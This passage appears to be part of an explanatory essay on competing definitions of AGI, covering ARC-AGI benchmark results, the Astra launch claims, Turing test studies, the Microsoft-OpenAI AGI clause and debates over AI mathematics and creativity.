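ARC Prize has since moved towards Mitchell's position. After testing o3, it made cost a required part of its reports. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that solving the puzzles by brute force with unlimited resources "would not represent true intelligence". Reporting cost makes scores much easier to compare. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

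Mitchell was more interested in whether o3 had understood the rules at all. She recalled a neural network that became very good at Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed. It had apparently learned which action suited each arrangement of pixels without learning what a paddle was.

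Her research group looked for the same weakness in o3, using simple puzzles that each depend on one concept. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, by Beger, Fu and colleagues, describes a puzzle about top and bottom in which o3 drew the correct grid but gave a rule that did not mention top or bottom and did not fit two of the examples. This case shows that o3 can draw a correct grid and still give a wrong rule, but it does not show how often this happens.

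For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, ARC Prize removed puzzles that exhaustive search could solve and designed new ones with several interacting rules, rules that depend on context, or shapes that stand for something else. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored about 3 percent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC Prize had tested a different version the previous December, and estimated that it would have scored about 4 percent in its cheaper mode and perhaps 15 to 20 percent with thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle. Most of the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over to harder puzzles in the same format.

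### The interview with Greg Kamradt

Scientific American covered these results in July 2025, when Béchard interviewed Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, for *AI’s Achilles Heel*. Kamradt said that each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle teaches a "mini skill" and then tests whether the solver can use it. Success therefore shows that a system can learn within a narrow area, which he did not regard as AGI.

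He gave two definitions of AGI. One, which follows Chollet's idea, is a system that learns as efficiently as a human. The other, based on observation, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that people can do and AI cannot.

A single problem is enough to show that AGI in the observational sense has not arrived, but proving its arrival is much harder, because a failure to find such problems may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place. Taken literally, the definition would also include physical tasks like riding a bicycle, one of Kamradt's examples of human learning, although ARC tests only what a system can do on a screen.

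It is also unclear what counts as a problem that people can do. ARC Prize had tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, and Kamradt said they scored 66 percent on average. The foundation's launch announcement gives an average of 60 percent on its semi-private puzzles, with two tries at each. Kamradt did not say which puzzles his figure covered, so the averages may come from different sets.

By either figure, the average participant missed at least a third of the puzzles. ARC Prize calls them solvable by humans because at least two participants solved each one within two tries. Kamradt said the combined answers of five to ten people would include a correct one for every puzzle. An AI system could therefore beat the average person and still fail puzzles that some people solve. Such a system would not be AGI under Kamradt's observational definition.

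That week the foundation was releasing a preview of ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with simple video games. Kamradt said that a test with one question and one answer can't measure planning or exploration. Players of the games get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. AI researchers had long used commercial games as tests, but the Internet is full of material about those, and a system can practise them billions of times. ARC Prize's games were new, and Kamradt said no AI had beaten even one level in the foundation's internal tests.

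### How AI caught up

ARC-AGI-2 did not stay difficult for long. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24 percent on the private puzzles. The competition allowed each entry only about $50 of computing, a limit that did not apply to commercial models. In 2026 the best of them scored about 80 percent, well above the average person's score, typically at a cost of one to several dollars a puzzle.

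The full version of ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for an even shorter time. ARC Prize released it in March 2026, with 135 games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported two scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

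Both cases used the same model but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model its task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to keep them within the model's length limit. ARC Prize tested each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

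| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score far more than having it reason more. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the lowest setting, compared with 62.7 percent on the highest setting without it. The 99.9 percent run also cost less than the 62.7 percent run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because Astra could build on its earlier work.

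Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet had made this mistake itself. The fair comparison is between Sol's score and Astra's 62.7 percent on the same harness, which is still a large improvement. The article's headline gives the harness too much credit, because the one behind the 99.9 percent score gave Astra a better memory but did not solve the games for it. Harnesses can also help other companies' models, as when one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

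The Standard score is better for comparing models, since every company's model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The higher score is arguably better for comparing models with people, because human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The foundation now publishes both scores.

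Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize based the human figures on tests with about 500 members of the public, counting only those who finished each level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra's notes, which give some idea of how it did this, used a compact shorthand it had invented for the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned.

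In these games, Astra matches people at learning from few actions, which is close to Kamradt's first definition of AGI. But the count of actions leaves out everything Astra learned during training. Chollet's definition includes that knowledge in what it takes to learn a skill, so by that standard the comparison with people is incomplete.

OpenAI used the result to support its claim that the AGI era had begun. Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, called Astra "the best model we've ever tested", but the foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and a system that masters them may still struggle with open-ended real-world problems.

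### Problems that people can do and AI cannot

Astra's score did not settle whether AGI had arrived under Kamradt's observational definition, because people could still look for problems elsewhere. Researchers at Google did so in November 2026, putting together 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity’s First Exam*, 2026). One requires looking at a picture of coffee mugs and counting those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

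For Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind team wrote questions and kept only those that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four attempts. It arranged these in groups of four closely related questions. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When the team required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related questions, these five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

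The team chose questions that a model had already gotten wrong, so the scores don't show how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. This selection isn't a problem for testing Kamradt's definition, because applying that definition means searching for such failures.

Whether the result counts against AGI depends on what "cannot" means. Each of the five best models got at least one answer right in every group of questions, so the exam offers little evidence against AGI if a single success is enough to show an ability. But even the best model still falls short if ability means succeeding dependably, as an employer would expect and as Marcus required in 2022.

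People would have to meet the same standard, however. Even when most people get a question right, some of them might get it wrong on another try, for example by miscounting coffee mugs. The models' clearest remaining weakness is vision. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of their wrong answers, and reasoning for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

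## Has AGI arrived? The answers of November 2025 and September 2026

Béchard returned to AGI in a Scientific American essay four months after his interview with Kamradt. The essay begins with a friend who thought AI had already reached humanlike intelligence. The friend said most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman, but people had changed the standard each time AI improved. Béchard agreed that the standard had changed.

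### Moving goalposts

Béchard draws on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people protect their special status by redefining what counts as real intelligence. When a machine masters an ability they had thought uniquely human, they dismiss that ability as mechanical. Béchard's clearest example is chess, which people saw as a symbol of thinking itself until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and which then suddenly counted for less. He jokes that an AI system must now also solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human".

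He adds that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "decisively passed" the Turing test in 2025 and that this barely made the news. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge exchanged messages for up to five minutes with two unseen partners at once, a person and an AI system, who both tried to seem human. The judge then had to pick the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 of these games.

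| AI system | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used some slang, mostly answered in fewer than five words and did not know much about the world. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person when it used this persona, but usually picked the person when it didn't, a difference that Béchard's word "decisively" doesn't reflect. Jones and Bergen don't think the need for a persona matters much, because a developer could train a model to behave that way by default.

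The format was also harder than the one in Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, where each judge talked to only one partner. In that study, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, and actual humans 67 percent.

It is less clear that the test measures intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of the 2025 games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a model had to withhold information to seem human. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

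Marcus complained in 2017, eight years before GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, that a chatbot could succeed by dodging questions. Researchers therefore had a reason to drop the test that was unrelated to human pride. Chess also turned out to be a poor proxy for thinking, because Deep Blue could play it and do little else.

Hofstadter's charge fits better when critics find a test's flaws only after a machine has passed it, or when they ask a machine to do something hardly any person can do, such as write prizewinning fiction. But people have also loosened the definition of AGI, for example by dropping physical tasks from it, and a wish to protect human status can't explain that.

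Béchard himself doesn't conclude that AGI has arrived, because he thinks something is still missing. He notes that complex reasoning remained a challenge for the models of 2025. But he suggests that AI looks uneven only because people measure it against themselves. Humans are uneven too. They reason adaptably, but the size of their skulls limits how much information they can store.

### The contract that depended on AGI

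While Béchard was writing, a large business deal depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI had planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) recounts what followed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to a December 2024 news report, a later agreement between the companies treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A narrow but lucrative product could in principle meet that standard.

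Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) described this as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. New terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032, even if the panel verified AGI sooner.

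Béchard asked how the experts would decide. Apparently they never had to, because the companies changed the terms again six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). He said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to "about this model". He left others to judge whether Astra qualified, but gave his own opinion on the call: "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Reece, 2026, *Reaching AGI*).

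Brockman did not make a formal declaration. When asked whether OpenAI was making one, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

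Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Both also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Under the October 2025 terms, an OpenAI declaration would have gone to the expert panel. By September 2026, Brockman could offer a personal opinion without that check, and Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

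The launch provided little evidence that Astra met the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. These figures compare Astra with another model, but the charter's definition compares AI with people. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also noted that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch.

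Outside experts were doubtful. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Humanity's First Exam later gave him some support, since even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer its easy questions consistently.

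Marcus was more positive about the model than about the claim. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum, he wrote that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because the model built and used symbolic models of the world, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade.

### Generality without competence

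Musser responded to OpenAI in Scientific American two weeks after the launch. He wrote that the meaning of AGI had shifted so much that by some older definitions it had arrived years ago, while by others AI still lacked essential faculties. He also updated Béchard's account, writing that researchers used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines to keep them apart, but the leading AI companies were now trying to erase it.

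Musser's main point is that people have confused generality with performance, the two axes of DeepMind's scheme. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general although they could barely put a sentence together. The AGI pioneers of the 1990s expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and become artificial superintelligence (ASI). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean ASI, or are really asking whether a machine has a soul or consciousness.

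"We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas says. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had declared that AGI had arrived, citing LLMs' emergent abilities. Like a chess engine, an LLM trains on one task, but mastering that task requires the broad knowledge Musser had described in 2023. Agüera y Arcas therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system much broader abilities. People can put almost any problem into words, and an LLM can use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

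Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to speak or understand words and still leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

His argument better explains why LLMs can *attempt* so many tasks than how well they do them. In 2024, GPT-4o could discuss almost anything but failed almost all of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. He could not fully answer this by calling it a failure of performance rather than generality, because somebody has to decide how well a system must do a task before the task counts towards its range. What he and Norvig announced in 2023 was only Emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale. Their claim therefore gives little support to Brockman's, which would not be news if AGI had already existed for three years.

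Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that today's systems don't deserve the "G" in AGI. He argues that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. It would not need to take in the whole Internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question.

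Bach's standard resembles Chollet's but is much stricter than human level, since he wants a machine to learn better than people do, and from less. Astra's quick learning in the ARC-AGI-3 games counts in its favour, but it had already gone through OpenAI's largest training run.

### The dispute in Nature

Researchers had argued over the efficiency of learning earlier that year. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test study) wrote in *Nature* that AGI was here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and prints philosophers' responses.

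Chen and his three colleagues use the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one. We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way. On that basis, they find the evidence that current LLMs have general intelligence stronger than the evidence we usually rely on when we credit a person with it.

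They reply to the complaint that LLMs need too much data by saying that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one year. This argument works for a skill that somebody has finished learning. It works less well for general intelligence, because that includes picking up new skills, sometimes from very few examples, which puts a slow learner at a disadvantage.

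They also reject requiring a body as biased towards humans, because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Daniel Story objected that they had defined AGI by what humans can do, so they had little reason to complain when critics included human abilities such as motor control.

Tim Maudlin argued against the reliance on behaviour. An enormous table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent, he said, so it matters how a system produces its answers. He grants that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe. His example is a good argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, but a weaker one against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because no real system can store an answer to every question, and one that solves new problems correctly must produce its answers some other way.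 The example also has little bearing on definitions of AGI that concern only what a system can do.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economically useful work. This history is selective, because the economic definition goes back at least to Gubrud's in 1997, which was already about practical jobs.

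They are more persuasive about reliability. In one experiment they cite, LLMs often rated news sources the same way people did but used different criteria, a difference that would matter on harder cases. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material explicitly mentioned the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also argued that LLMs lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks and needed people to set up and correct their work. The point about long tasks has held up worst, because agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

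### Mathematics and the creative spark

In Musser's article, Goertzel objected that Astra still lacked a creative spark. He had been using the model and valued the time it saved, but he found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself more slowly.

Quattrociocchi and his colleagues had taken a similar view of AI mathematics. AI had by then solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that these proofs came mainly from searching and recombining known techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

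That explanation doesn't fit the results of autumn 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Obscurity can't explain why such frequently mentioned problems had stayed open. AI also did more than search for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bubeck had given in 2023 as an example of a theorem that would show a model could discover new knowledge.

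Some of the most important results came from models that the public, including Goertzel, could not use:

- **Navier–Stokes.** Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, which then helped to formalise and verify it.
- **3SUM and shortest paths.** Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast any program can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.
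- **Cohen–Lenstra.** Google DeepMind proved one case of this conjecture in number theory with an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, as Radar Digital reported in December 2026.

Astra itself made a smaller contribution at its launch, helping to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Goertzel may therefore have been right about the model he tried. But if his objection means that AI can only do faster what people can already do, it no longer holds for AI in general, because experts had known these problems for years and had not solved them.

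The proofs can be creative even if they recombine known ideas. Human mathematicians do that too, and finding a combination that every expert has missed is a large part of what people mean by creativity in mathematics. The results are weaker evidence of another part of creativity, deciding what to ask, because people had posed these problems and, in at least one case, a mathematician guided the work.

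### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. For the Turing test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities. The society also warned against crediting Astra with all of a company's best results, since results in different fields may come from different models.

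The comparison includes the ten tasks that Marcus chose with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and cited in his answer to Huang. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game, turning written proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

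Astra's record is relevant to some of these tasks. It mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are much simpler than commercial games, and helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof. Marcus and Brundage set the tasks before Astra existed, so they can't be accused of raising the standard in response to it. But hardly anyone could write the screenplay, and few people could do eight of the ten, so a system could fall short of their threshold and still be more versatile than most humans.
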